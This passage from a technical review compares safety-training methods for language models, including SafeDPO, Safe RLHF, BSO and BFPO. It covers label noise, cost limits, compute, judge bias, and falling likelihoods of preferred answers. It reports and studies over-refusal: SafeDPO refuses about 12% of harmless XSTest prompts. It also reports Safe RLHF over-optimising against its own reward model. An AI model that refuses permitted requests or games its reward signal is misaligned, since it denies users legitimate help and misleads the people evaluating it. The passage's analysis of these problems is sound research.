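- Both labels are right in 77% of copies, and the safe y3 wins.
- Only y2 has the wrong label in about 11%. The pair looks like two safe answers, so the annotators' choice stands and y2 usually wins.
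- Only y3 has the wrong label in about 11%. The pair looks like two unsafe answers, and the rule drops it.
- Both labels are wrong in about 1%, and y2 wins.

Overall, y3 wins 7.9 times as often as y2. Without a margin, the loss for this pair is lowest at a finite gap, βm = 2.06. Since y2 led by 1.5 points in helpfulness, this gap is equivalent to a penalty of about 3.6 on y2.

This does little damage if β is small. With β = 0.1, the gap m is about 21, and training to that point would reduce the odds of y2 against y3 by a factor of almost a billion. In theory, then, SafeDPO can tolerate a lot of random error.

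Experiments with ordinary DPO are less encouraging. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, to prefer the answer labelled safer in each PKU pair, after reversing the labels on some pairs at random. The table shows the percentage of test answers that one classifier flagged as unsafe, which was 73% before training.

| Pairs reversed | DPO | IPO | Dr.DPO | CompassDPO |
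|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.1 | 61.7 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| 10% | 60.8 | 62.5 | 19.9 | 17.0 |
| 20% | 66.3 | 65.9 | 24.6 | 18.9 |
| 30% | 69.1 | 68.8 | 32.0 | 22.1 |

With 30% of the pairs reversed, most pairs still favor the safer answer, but DPO lost about three quarters of its safety gain. Dr.DPO, an earlier method that guards against unreliable pairs, and CompassDPO both held up better. CompassDPO limits the influence of pairs with very high losses and partly reverses a few that conflict with what the model has already learned.

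Liu and colleagues didn't test SafeDPO, and DPO worked poorly on this model even with clean data. Also, a single wrong safety label often causes the sorting rule to drop the pair or leave it unchanged rather than reverse it. SafeDPO may therefore be less sensitive to label errors than the table suggests. Training it on deliberately corrupted labels would test this.

Yang and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the pairs and also found that DPO performed much worse. The method that held up best in their tests took its preferences from a public cost model trained on PKU data without the added errors, so the comparison favours that method. Still, the result suggests that label-based losses lose some protection against bad labels by doing without a cost model.

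Averaging can't fix systematic errors. If annotators consistently overlook one kind of harm, sorting treats answers with that harm as safe, and the hard constraint then allows them.

### Coverage of the model's answers

To prove that BSO finds the best model, Nguyen and colleagues assume that every possible pair of answers has some chance of appearing in the data. Kim and colleagues have the reference model write the answers, which is nearly equivalent if the data are unlimited. But both teams used a training set of about 27,000 pairs.

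A loss of this kind does not constrain the probability of an answer that never appears in the data. If no pair includes y2, the pairs determine only the relative probabilities of y1, y3 and y4. The loss is the same whether y2 has a probability of zero or 99%, because scaling the other three probabilities down together leaves every gap unchanged.

The usual reply is that a neural network doesn't learn about each answer separately, so lowering the probability of one set of instructions for poisoning someone should also lower the probability of similar instructions. Reasonable evidence supports this. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO to prefer the safer answer in each PKU pair and tested it on four other collections of prompts.

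The share of answers that one classifier labeled unsafe fell from 55% to 14% on the Do-Not-Answer prompts and from 88% to 41% on HarmBench. The average unsafe rate over the four collections was 27% after training, about the same as on PKU's own test prompts. But the share of HarmBench answers that a second classifier labeled unsafe rose from 24% to 29%.

SafeDPO also works on models other than those that wrote the training answers. The PKU answers came from Llama models, but Kim and colleagues got harmless ratios of 96.4% and 95.5% with Qwen models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the Qwen models on the PKU data, which would have made the models' own answers more like those in the pairs. The test prompts came from the same data set, so these results don't show how well SafeDPO works on unfamiliar requests.

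Training with these losses makes unsafe answers less likely in situations that resemble the training data, but it does not constrain every answer. Testing is needed to measure how much less likely unsafe answers become.

### Reaching the optimum

SafeDPO's optimum lies at an infinite gap, so training can never reach it. A cost model judged about 97% of SafeDPO's answers harmless, and GPT-4 judged 100% harmless. On a smaller set of 100 prompts, five human annotators judged 94.3% of its answers safe.

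In the four-answer example, a penalty of about 2.9 would leave an unsafe share of 3%. The comparison is only illustrative, but a model trained towards an infinite penalty can end up with the same unsafe share as one trained under a modest finite penalty.

Training for longer may not help, because a model can keep lowering its training loss without getting closer to satisfying the constraint on new prompts. When Liu and colleagues ran DPO on Pythia-2.8B for three passes over the data, each update depended increasingly on a small number of training pairs, while accuracy on held-out pairs stalled or fell. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report severe overfitting in safety training, and attribute it to models learning the two answers of a pair unequally well.

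No method reaches its optimum, so Safe RLHF may also miss its limit. But Safe RLHF generates and scores answers during training, so a developer can see whether the average score is above the limit and continue training if it is. In the label-based methods, the loss on a fixed set of pairs doesn't show how often the model gives unsafe answers, so the developer has to test the model separately.

### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

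Ji and colleagues argue that different harms call for different responses, so safety isn't binary. A penalty based on safe/unsafe labels can't distinguish between harms. In the four-answer example, y2 is about 12 times as likely as y4 without a penalty, and any finite penalty leaves that ratio unchanged because it lowers both rewards by the same amount.

A limit on the average harm score can treat minor and severe harms differently. Suppose safe answers score 0, y2 scores 0.5 for a minor harm, and y4 scores 5 for a severe one. Under a limit of 0.1, the best model gives y2 a probability of 20% and y4 a probability of 0.002%. It gives more unsafe answers than the best model under the 10% limit, but almost none of them are severe.

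Safe/unsafe labels mark an insult and instructions for making a weapon as equally unsafe. Under the hard constraint this wouldn't matter, because the model would never give either answer. But models trained with SafeDPO still give some unsafe answers, and the labels have no influence on which kind they give.

With safe/unsafe labels, an answer that barely counts as unsafe gets an infinite penalty, while one that barely counts as safe gets none. A cost model would score both near zero, so a limit on average cost would treat them almost alike. A small disagreement between annotators can therefore decide whether the model should give an answer often or never.

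One argument for leaving severity out is that it is harder than safety for both people and classifiers to judge. Ji and colleagues' classifier was right about safety 93% of the time but about severity only 85% of the time, and it recognised fewer than half of the minor harms. A finer scale would give the loss more information but also introduce more errors.

The derivation of BSO would allow a finer scale, because the formula for the best model does not require h to be 0 or 1. Using grades between 0 and 1 would penalize severe harms more than mild ones. Nguyen and colleagues mention richer safety annotations as future work.

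SafeDPO also doesn't let developers choose what rate of unsafe answers to tolerate. Adjusting the margin doesn't set this rate, because it doesn't change which model is best. This strictness may be a disadvantage for a general assistant, and Kim and colleagues link the hard constraint to SafeDPO refusing harmless requests more often.

### Other convex losses

Kim and colleagues claim that SafeDPO's guarantees also hold for any loss of the form g(βm) with g convex. They call this general method SafeDAA, after "direct alignment algorithms".

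Convexity isn't enough for this, because IPO's squared loss is convex too and has a finite target. Written in the same form, IPO with a margin has the loss

(βm − Δ − 1/2)²

on a mixed pair. It is lowest at m = (Δ + 1/2)/β.

The four-answer example shows how much probability unsafe answers keep. The table assumes that each of the five sorted pairs appears once, that y1 beats y3, and that β = 1.

| Margin Δ | Target for βm in a mixed pair | Unsafe share, squared loss | Unsafe share, logistic loss |
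|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 38% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 0.003% | 0% |

Under the squared loss, the best model no longer satisfies the hard constraint, and changing the margin changes the best model. With β = 0.1 the practical effect would be small, because only about 0.4% of the best model's answers are unsafe even without a margin. A developer could then also use the margin to choose how strongly the best model avoids unsafe answers.

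The squared loss also changes the relative probabilities of safe answers. If annotators prefer y1 to y3 in 88% of comparisons, the logistic loss makes y1 about 7.4 times as likely as y3, while the squared loss makes it only about 1.5 times as likely. So even among safe answers, the trained model differs from the one Proposition 4.2 describes.

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βm), fails differently because it is zero for any gap of at least 1/β, so many models minimize it. In the four-answer example with β = 1 and no margin, one of these models gives unsafe answers a total probability of 17%. A margin raises the required gap, which again changes the set of best models by ruling some out. Alami and colleagues used this loss, under the name Safe-SLiC, for one of their safety-trained Falcon models.

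The recipe keeps unsafe answers out of the best model if the loss always falls as the gap grows. The BSO losses meet this condition because the weight on each pair is always positive. Kim and colleagues left IPO-style versions for future work, so they have no results on whether a finite target for the gap would make the trained model less safe.

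## Comparison with training under an explicit cost limit

In theory the hard constraint is stricter than an average-cost limit, but trained models don't fully satisfy it, so only experiments can show which approach leaves fewer unsafe answers. Most of the evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained SafeDPO and Safe RLHF from the same starting model. Every judge rated a larger share of SafeDPO's answers safe, though the lead among human judges is too small to distinguish from chance. The judges disagree about which method's answers are more helpful.

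### How Safe RLHF enforces its limit

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, then a cost model, then the language model. The reward model learns from helpfulness comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model learns from safety comparisons and safety labels together. If annotators judged answer y_a more harmful than y_b, the loss for the pair is

−log σ(c(y_a) − c(y_b)) − log σ(s_a · c(y_a)) − log σ(s_b · c(y_b)),

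where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. Dai and colleagues interpret the last two terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, which has a score of zero.

In the third stage, the language model writes answers to a set of prompts and the two networks score them. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then makes answers with a high value of r − λc more likely. The average harm score has to stay at or below a limit b, and the multiplier λ enforces this. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies a similar procedure to multimodal models, gives the update as

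ln λ_new = ln λ_old + a · λ_old · J,

where a is a step size and J is the amount by which the average harm score exceeds the limit, estimated from a moving average of recent scores.

Suppose a = 0.1 and the average cost is one point over the limit. If λ is 1, one update raises λ by about 11%. If λ is already 5, the same excess raises it by 65%. When the average cost falls below the limit, J is negative and λ shrinks. *Safe RLHF-V* also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so reward and cost have equal weight at λ = 1, and cost has 80% of the weight at λ = 4.

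The pressure towards safety therefore eases once the model meets the limit. Dai and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it keeps training from reducing helpfulness to gain more safety than the developer asked for. But it also means that Safe RLHF isn't designed to eliminate the last unsafe answers, and the number that remain depends on the limit.

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions. In each round they collected new answers from the current model, had crowdworkers annotate them, and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers from the model. The share of test answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also preferred the final model to Alpaca-7B. Its leads in Elo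 rating correspond to winning about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

### Whether the multiplier and the cost model are necessary

Dai and colleagues tested the moving multiplier by also training with seven fixed weights on the harm score, from 0.01 to 100. Low weights improved helpfulness but reduced safety, while high weights improved safety but reduced helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

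This is a little surprising, because the best model under a limit is also the best model under some fixed penalty. The right weight may have been between two of the tested values. Or the moving multiplier may help the training process without changing its goal, for example by weighting safety heavily early in training and less later. A finer search around 1 and 2 would help distinguish these explanations. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of a moving multiplier.

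In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the output of an ordinary safety classifier, and the model's safety improved much less. This suggests that safety comparisons gave the reinforcement learner useful information that yes-or-no labels lacked. A score that separates bad answers from worse ones can guide the learner toward safer answers even when all its answers to a prompt are unsafe. SafeDPO doesn't rely on such a score, because it learns from pairs that already include a safe answer.

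### Offline methods that keep a cost signal

Several methods keep the average-cost constraint but replace PPO with training on preference pairs. C-DPO still adjusts λ during training. SACPO (Wachi et al., 2024) trains for helpfulness and then for safety, and its variant P-SACPO merges the models from the two stages.

Huang and colleagues' method, CAN, calculates λ first, then trains the language model once with that value. It has two versions, MoCAN and PeCAN. In their preprint, Kim and colleagues object that these offline methods all relax the hard constraint and need safety comparisons as well as safety labels.

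### What each method requires

The table compares the requirements of Safe RLHF and SafeDPO. Kim and colleagues measured the times on a machine with 16 A100 graphics processors.

| Requirement | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | yes | yes |
| Safety labels | yes | yes |
| Safety comparisons | yes | no |
| Networks needed to train the language model | six | two |
| New answers during training | yes | no |
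| Training stages after fine-tuning | three | one |
| Total time for those stages | about 9.8 hours | about 23 minutes |
| Extra settings | the cost limit, two settings for λ, several for PPO, and the learning rate and length of training for two scoring models | the margin Δ |

SafeDPO was about 25 times faster. Almost all of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which took more than nine hours because the model had to keep generating new answers. The cost model took only 19 minutes to train, so a developer who already has safety comparisons can get a graded harm score with little extra training time and use it in an offline method such as C-DPO.

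The amount of annotation is harder to compare. SafeDPO needs one fewer judgement per pair, but both methods need people or a classifier to label every answer. Dai and colleagues also collected new annotations in each of their three rounds, while a single pass over a public data set requires no new ones.

### The main comparison

Kim and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K for both training and testing. They took a version of Alpaca-7B built on Llama 2, fine-tuned it on the data set, and used the result as the starting point for SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and the DPO baselines. Each trained model then generated one answer to each test prompt.

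The "unified" Beaver reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project scored the answers. An answer counted as harmless if its harm score was zero or lower. The helpfulness scale is the same as before, with the starting model at 0 and DPO-Helpful at 10. GPT-4 separately scored each answer for safety, from 0 to 10, and for helpfulness, from 1 to 10. Answers with safety scores above 5 counted as harmless.

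| Method | Harmless, cost model | Average harm score | Helpfulness, reward model | Harmless, GPT-4 | Helpfulness, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.49% | 0.77 | 0.00 | 53.01% | 4.25 |
| Safe RLHF | 88.97% | −3.63 | 4.23 | 96.62% | 7.68 |
| SACPO | 89.60% | −4.34 | 2.80 | 96.12% | 7.59 |
| P-SACPO | 85.46% | −4.16 | 3.88 | 94.11% | 7.69 |
| SafeDPO | 96.87% | −5.97 | 4.61 | 100.00% | 8.14 |

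SafeDPO's safety lead over Safe RLHF is too large to be explained by chance in which prompts were tested. According to the cost model, only SafeDPO's answer was safe on 72 of the 798 prompts, and only Safe RLHF's was safe on 9. If the two models were equally safe, a split this uneven would have a probability far below one in a billion. In GPT-4's evaluation, there were 27 prompts on which only SafeDPO was safe and none on which only Safe RLHF was.

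Kim and colleagues also ran each method with three random seeds. The average harm score was −6.23 for SafeDPO and −2.66 for Safe RLHF, a gap of more than five standard errors. Average helpfulness was 4.38 for SafeDPO and 3.25 for Safe RLHF, a gap of only about two standard errors, which is weak evidence with three runs each. Safe RLHF's results varied roughly five times as much between seeds as SafeDPO's, so a developer using Safe RLHF would need more runs to be confident of getting a good model.

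The cost model also makes errors, and its labels matched about 86% of human safety labels in Dai and colleagues' tests. At that error rate, a measured unsafe share of 3% isn't a reliable estimate of the true share, although the ranking of the methods may still be right.

### Results for MoCAN and PeCAN

Kim and colleagues trained the two CAN methods with several values of λ and judged them with the same Beaver networks.

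| Method | λ | Harmless ratio | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeCAN | 3.2 | 90.63% | 0.61 |
| PeCAN | 1.0 | 87.88% | 0.85 |
| PeCAN | 0.15 | 48.38% | 5.35 |
| MoCAN | 2.0 | 49.75% | 5.97 |
| MoCAN | 0.9 | 45.13% | 6.02 |
| MoCAN | 0.5 | 40.13% | 6.51 |
| MoCAN | 0.1 | 40.50% | 5.97 |

None of these runs comes close to SafeDPO in both safety and helpfulness, but the tested values of λ leave gaps. PeCAN's harmless ratio rises by almost 40 points between λ = 0.15 and λ = 1.0, with no run in between. MoCAN was still getting safer at its highest λ, so a larger value might have done better. Both methods also started from Alpaca-7B without the extra fine-tuning that SafeDPO's starting model received.

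### Larger and smaller models

SafeDPO's safety held up across five models with the same settings. The two smallest are Qwen 2.5 models and the others are Llama models.

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 8B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless ratio | 96.38% | 95.50% | 97.24% | 97.88% | 97.00% |
| Helpfulness | 4.40 | 4.43 | 4.86 | 4.29 | 7.60 |

Kim and colleagues don't report baselines at the other sizes, so these runs don't show whether SafeDPO would also beat Safe RLHF there. The high helpfulness score at 13 billion parameters is also hard to interpret, because a larger model may write more helpful answers before any preference training, and the paper doesn't give that model's starting score.

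### How the choice of judge changes the ranking

In reinforcement learning, a language model can learn to write answers that the scoring network overrates, so that its score rises faster than its quality. Kim and colleagues checked for this by evaluating the same methods with the older "v1.0" Beaver models, which have nearly the same training data, architecture and settings as the networks used to train Safe RLHF.

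The helpfulness ranking reversed. The table also includes the human judgements described below.

| Judge of helpfulness | Starting model | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Beaver reward model | 0.00 | 4.23 | 4.61 |
| v1.0 Beaver reward model, scaled 0–10 | 0.19 | 10.00 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.68 | 8.14 |
| Human annotators, share rated helpful | 86.8% | 49.7% | 49.9% |

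Safe RLHF has a very large lead under the v1.0 judge, but no other judge confirms it, so Kim and colleagues are probably right that Safe RLHF had over-optimised against its own reward model. The unified judges are a better choice but still not fully independent, because their training data came from all three rounds of the Safe RLHF project.

The v1.0 cost model also gave Safe RLHF a better average harm score than SafeDPO (−11.8 against −7.7, where lower is better), but it classified 8.75% of Safe RLHF's answers as unsafe, compared with 4% of SafeDPO's. Safe RLHF had the better average despite its additional unsafe answers because its safe answers scored very low, and a constraint on average cost allows this.

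That result also suggests Safe RLHF could have been safer under a different limit. If the training cost model gave similar scores, the average was far below zero, so λ would have been shrinking unless the limit was also very low. Kim and colleagues took the limit from the original paper and didn't vary it, although they tried several margins for SafeDPO. Running Safe RLHF with several limits would show how helpful each method is at the same rate of unsafe answers.

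GPT-4 has a different bias. It tends to rate harmful answers as unhelpful. In one example, a user asked for the best scams to take people's money. A detailed list of scams scored 1 or 2 out of 10 for helpfulness, depending on the grading instructions, while SafeDPO's suggestion to start a business or sell things online scored between 8 and 10.

The instructions also affected how much SafeDPO led Safe RLHF on helpfulness. With two sets of instructions, SafeDPO beat the starting model about 6 percentage points more often than Safe RLHF did, and with a third set, 24 points more often.

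Comparing only safe answers removes most of this bias. On prompts where both methods answered safely, GPT-5.1 rated SafeDPO more helpful 60% of the time and Safe RLHF 40%. This is better evidence than the overall GPT-4 scores that SafeDPO doesn't gain safety by making its safe answers less helpful, though it still relies on one language model as the judge.

### The human evaluation

Kim and colleagues also asked people to judge the starting model and the models trained with Safe RLHF and SafeDPO. Each model wrote two answers to each of the last 100 test prompts, and five annotators labelled every answer as safe or unsafe and as helpful or unhelpful.

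| Method | Rated safe | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.0% | 86.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% |

The safety gap between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF is 1.1 percentage points, and the paper gives no error bars. Five annotators each judged 200 answers per method, which makes 1,000 judgements per method. Even if these were all independent, the margin of error on the gap would be about 2 points either way. But judgements of the same answer tend to agree, and counting each answer as one independent unit raises the margin to almost 5 points. The gap could easily be due to chance.

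Comparing the methods prompt by prompt might narrow that margin, but the paper reports only the totals. If answers were independent, a study would need roughly 7,600 from each method to reliably detect a real difference of 1.1 points.

The helpfulness gap is smaller still, at 0.2 points, or about two judgements in a thousand. The margin of error could be as large as 10 points, so this doesn't show that the methods are equally helpful. The evaluation does show that both methods made the starting model much safer.

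Annotators rated the starting model the most helpful of the three, while the unified reward model and GPT-4 rated it the least helpful. Kim and colleagues told the annotators to count an answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, even if the answer was harmful, so refusing a harmful request counted as unhelpful. The figure of about 50% for the two safety-trained models mostly reflects how many test prompts asked for something harmful, and is a poor measure of how well the models answer ordinary questions.

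### Limits of the comparison

The setup may have disadvantaged some of the baselines. Kim and colleagues reduced the batch size for Safe RLHF to 8 because larger batches exceeded the available memory. Smaller batches make reinforcement learning noisier, which might explain some of the variation between seeds, and they could also have slowed training.

Kim and colleagues used published models for SACPO and P-SACPO instead of training their own. Those models were trained on the same data set but may not have started from the same model as SafeDPO, so differences in earlier fine-tuning could account for some of the gap.

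The Safe RLHF baseline also seems to have been trained for only one round on a fixed data set. Dai and colleagues got their best result after three rounds with new attack prompts and annotations. The experiment therefore compares the two training methods on the same data, but doesn't test SafeDPO against the full Safe RLHF procedure.

Nguyen and colleagues ran both methods as baselines in their BSO experiments and had no stake in which of the two did better, so their results provide an independent check. However, the size of SafeDPO's lead is unclear from their charts.

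### BFPO and reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues compared BFPO to reinforcement learning without a cost limit. Their baseline, MORL, used PPO to maximise scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model that rates both helpfulness and harmlessness. ArmoRM's training data did not include answers from the model in the experiment.

| Starting point | Method | Harmless answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
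| Mistral-7B | MORL | 64.88% | 10.83 |
| Mistral-7B | BFPO | 95.24% | 13.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, red-teaming data | MORL | 65.02% | 13.07 |
| Zephyr-7B, red-teaming data | BFPO | 88.79% | 14.41 |

Zephyr's answers were harmless 62.94% of the time before this training, so MORL gained only 2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ArmoRM scored good and bad answers too similarly for the model to learn from them. If so, the result is evidence against relying on off-the-shelf reward models, but not against Safe RLHF, which trains its cost model on the relevant answers. It does mean that a developer usually can't download such a model instead of training one.

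Zhang and colleagues also compared BFPO with two finished models, Beaver from the Safe RLHF project and Meta's Llama 2. Beaver scored 1.00 on AlpacaEval and averaged 71.80 on safety, while Llama 2 scored 7.60 and 73.80. BFPO scored 13.33 and 77.16 after one round of training on much less data.

These comparisons are weak evidence about the training methods, because the three models have different base models. BFPO started from Mistral-7B and learned from a large set of general instructions, which probably explains much of its lead on AlpacaEval. The safety score also averages two quite different measures, the share of harmless answers and accuracy on safety questions. Beaver's average of 71.80 could result from giving harmless answers as often as BFPO but having 48% accuracy on the safety questions, compared with BFPO's 59%.

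### When a cost limit is worth its price

The evidence favours SafeDPO over a single round of Safe RLHF for a developer who has labelled pairs and wants as few unsafe answers as possible. Every judge counted at least as many safe answers from SafeDPO, and it took a small fraction of the computing time. A cost limit makes more sense when the developer needs something that the labels can't provide.

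One such case is a general assistant that gets mostly harmless requests. Its developer may accept a few mildly unsafe answers in return for fewer needless refusals. SafeDPO refused harmless requests more often than Safe RLHF did. A limit lets the developer set that balance directly, at least as the cost model measures it. Another reason to use a limit is that yes-or-no labels ignore how unsafe an answer is.

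The ability to keep finding new failures is a weaker argument for an explicit cost limit. Safe RLHF scores the model's own answers during training, and Dai and colleagues' repeated attacks probably contributed a lot to their final result. But a developer using SafeDPO or BFPO can also collect and label new answers between rounds of training, much as Zhang and colleagues did with Zephyr.

An average limit is a poor choice if even rare failures are unacceptable. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two newer methods that address this weakness while keeping an explicit constraint. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the expected cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence. RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, so very safe answers can't simply cancel out dangerous ones.

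The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates an answer. This could suit a developer who expects to change the balance often, since Safe RLHF and the label-based methods all need more training to change it.

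## Over-refusal, falling likelihoods and tests by other groups

A model can score well on safety by refusing every request that sounds dangerous. The PKU test prompts don't reveal this well, because most of them do invite harm. Kim and colleagues therefore also tested their models on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts that Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. Some of the harmless prompts use the same words as harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty.

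### Results on XSTest

GPT-5.1 judged the answers. Full and partial refusals of harmless prompts both counted as over-refusal. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Harmless prompts refused, of 250 | Over-refusal | Unsafe answers, of 200 | Harmless ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Helpful | 0 | 0% | 171 | 14.5% |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 1 | 0.4% | 147 | 26.5% |
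| DPO-Harmless | 10 | 4.0% | 37 | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 8 | 3.2% | 31 | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 6 | 2.4% | 28 | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 3 | 1.2% | 31 | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 31 | 12.4% | 0 | 100% |

SafeDPO refused 23 more harmless prompts than Safe RLHF and gave 31 fewer unsafe answers. Both differences are too large to be due to chance in which prompts were chosen. On prompts like these, the true over-refusal rate is probably between 9% and 17% for SafeDPO and between 2% and 6% for Safe RLHF.

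SafeDPO's perfect safety score comes from only 200 prompts, so its true rate of unsafe answers could be as high as about 1.5%. GPT judges may also be lenient towards SafeDPO. On the PKU prompts, GPT-4 rated none of SafeDPO's answers unsafe, while the other judges rated some unsafe.

SafeDPO's 12.4% refusal rate doesn't apply to everyday use, because XSTest's harmless prompts were designed to provoke refusals. If one in twenty harmless requests were as confusing as these prompts and the models never refused the rest, SafeDPO would refuse about 0.6% of harmless requests and Safe RLHF about 0.2%.

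SafeDPO may be no worse than the other methods at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. This can be roughly checked with d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well a detector separates two classes, regardless of how readily it flags something. If every safe answer to a harmful prompt is a refusal and SafeDPO's true unsafe rate is 1.5%, its d′ is about 3.3, the same as P-SACPO's and higher than Safe RLHF's 2.9. By this estimate, SafeDPO and P-SACPO differ mainly in how readily they refuse.

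### Possible causes of the extra refusals

Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the hard constraint. They suggest that the trained model becomes cautious in borderline cases because the best model under this constraint never gives an unsafe answer. Methods that limit the average cost can leave some probability on doubtful answers, which reduces over-refusal.

The constraint doesn't require caution with harmless prompts. Advice on a video game is safe, so the best model under the hard constraint gives it as readily as before. Over-refusal can arise only if the model confuses harmless prompts with harmful ones.

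Suppose a model can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it has to treat them alike. It can comply or refuse, and complying scores two points higher on helpfulness. The reference model does each half the time, and β = 1. If a tenth of the prompts are harmful, a penalty of 5 on unsafe answers reduces the average lead of complying from 2 points to 1.5, and the best model still complies 82% of the time. An infinite penalty makes it refuse every time. Kim and colleagues' explanation therefore works in theory for a model that can't tell the prompts apart.

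SafeDPO's loss is less extreme, because confused prompts produce conflicting pairs. For a harmful prompt, the refusal always wins. For a harmless one, both answers are safe and the helpful one wins 88% of the time. If every prompt has one such pair, the loss is lowest at these refusal rates:

| Share of the prompts that are harmful | Refusals, no margin | Refusals, Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 23% |
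| 30% | 38% | 55% |
| 50% | 56% | 99.97% |

The margin hardly matters when few of the confusing prompts are harmful, but once about half of them are, it turns a slight tendency to refuse into near-certain refusal. In the PKU data, prompts that sound harmful usually are, so a large margin could plausibly cause many needless refusals. Under Proposition 4.4, the margin leaves the best model unchanged, but the proposition doesn't cover this case because it assumes the model can treat each prompt separately.

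The training data may also explain the over-refusal. The safe answer in a mixed pair may usually be a refusal, and there may be too few harmless prompts to teach the model when refusing is wrong. Neither explanation is enough alone, because DPO-Harmless trained on the same prompts, with the same safe winner in nearly every mixed pair, and refused only 10 harmless prompts, while SafeDPO refused 31. The two methods differ in the margin and in how they treat pairs whose labels match.

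Kim and colleagues report one XSTest result for SafeDPO, presumably at their usual margin of 10. They had already trained SafeDPO with smaller margins and DPO-Harmless with a margin of 10, so running XSTest on those models would show how much the margin affects the result.

### Refusals as a learned habit

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind BFPO, studied how models learn to refuse and why later training undoes it. They gave two chat models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of answers to harmless instructions and more than 20% of answers to harmful ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began half of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot provide information".

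Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on a mix of harmful and harmless instructions, using three kinds of answer to the harmful ones: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, and a natural safe reply written for each prompt. Within about 100 steps, the models reproduced either fixed sentence almost perfectly, even for harmful prompts outside the training set. They conclude that a model learns a stock refusal much as it learns any constant string, with little connection to what the prompt means.

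In their own XSTest results, Llama-3-8B refused harmless prompts at comparable rates whether it had trained on natural safe replies or on fixed refusals. The results don't show this kind of habit spreading to harmless prompts that contain alarming words, though it easily could. Nine tenths of the instructions in that training set were harmless, which may have prevented over-refusal in both cases.

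It's also unclear how many of the safe winners in the PKU data are refusals. Some are fuller replies, such as the answer that suggested ways for the frustrated pet owner to calm down. Counting the refusals among the safe winners in mixed pairs would show how far these findings apply to SafeDPO.

The same experiments also raise a concern about how long safety lasts. Zhang and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO on PKU pairs of safe and unsafe answers, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions. They compared these models with others trained on pairs that favour natural, helpful safe answers. The table gives the share of harmful answers to AdvBench requests.

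| Model | PKU pairs, after DPO | PKU pairs, after further fine-tuning | Natural answers, after DPO | Natural answers, after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.06% | 75.4% | 0.19% | 71.3% |
| Alpaca | 66.3% | 86.8% | 58.1% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna | 7.6% | 48.5% | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Natural answers helped a little, but harmless fine-tuning still removed most of the protection in Mistral and Vicuna. The method also loses a major advantage of label-based training because, for each prompt, it samples 50 answers from the model and uses a reward model and a cost model to choose the pair.

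Zhang and colleagues didn't test SafeDPO. Its loss on a mixed pair is the DPO loss with a margin, so there is no obvious reason to expect its safety to last much longer than DPO's under further fine-tuning. A developer who plans to fine-tune the model further should retest its safety afterwards.

### How a preferred answer can become less likely

Training on preference pairs can also make the winning answers less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. The DPO and SafeDPO losses depend on the model only through the gap m, the winner's change in log probability minus the loser's. If the safe winner's log probability rises by 10 and the unsafe loser's falls by 40, the gap is 50. The gap and the loss are the same if the two log probabilities fall by 30 and 80, but the safe answer has then become about 10^13 times less likely.

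The loss does push the winner up and the loser down. The winner can still fall because both answers depend on the same parameters. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log probabilities, the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A small training step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, so that approximately

change in log π_θ(y_w | x) ∝ ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l,

change in log π_θ(y_l | x) ∝ g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖².

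If ‖g_w‖² = 1, ‖g_l‖² = 4 and g_w · g_l = 1.6, the winner changes by −0.6 and the loser by −2.4. Both become less likely, but the gap widens by 1.8, so the loss falls. This happens when the loser has the larger gradient and the two gradients point in similar directions. A short, predictable refusal paired with a long harmful answer might meet these conditions, since predictable words usually have small gradients and a long answer's gradient is the sum of the gradients of many words.

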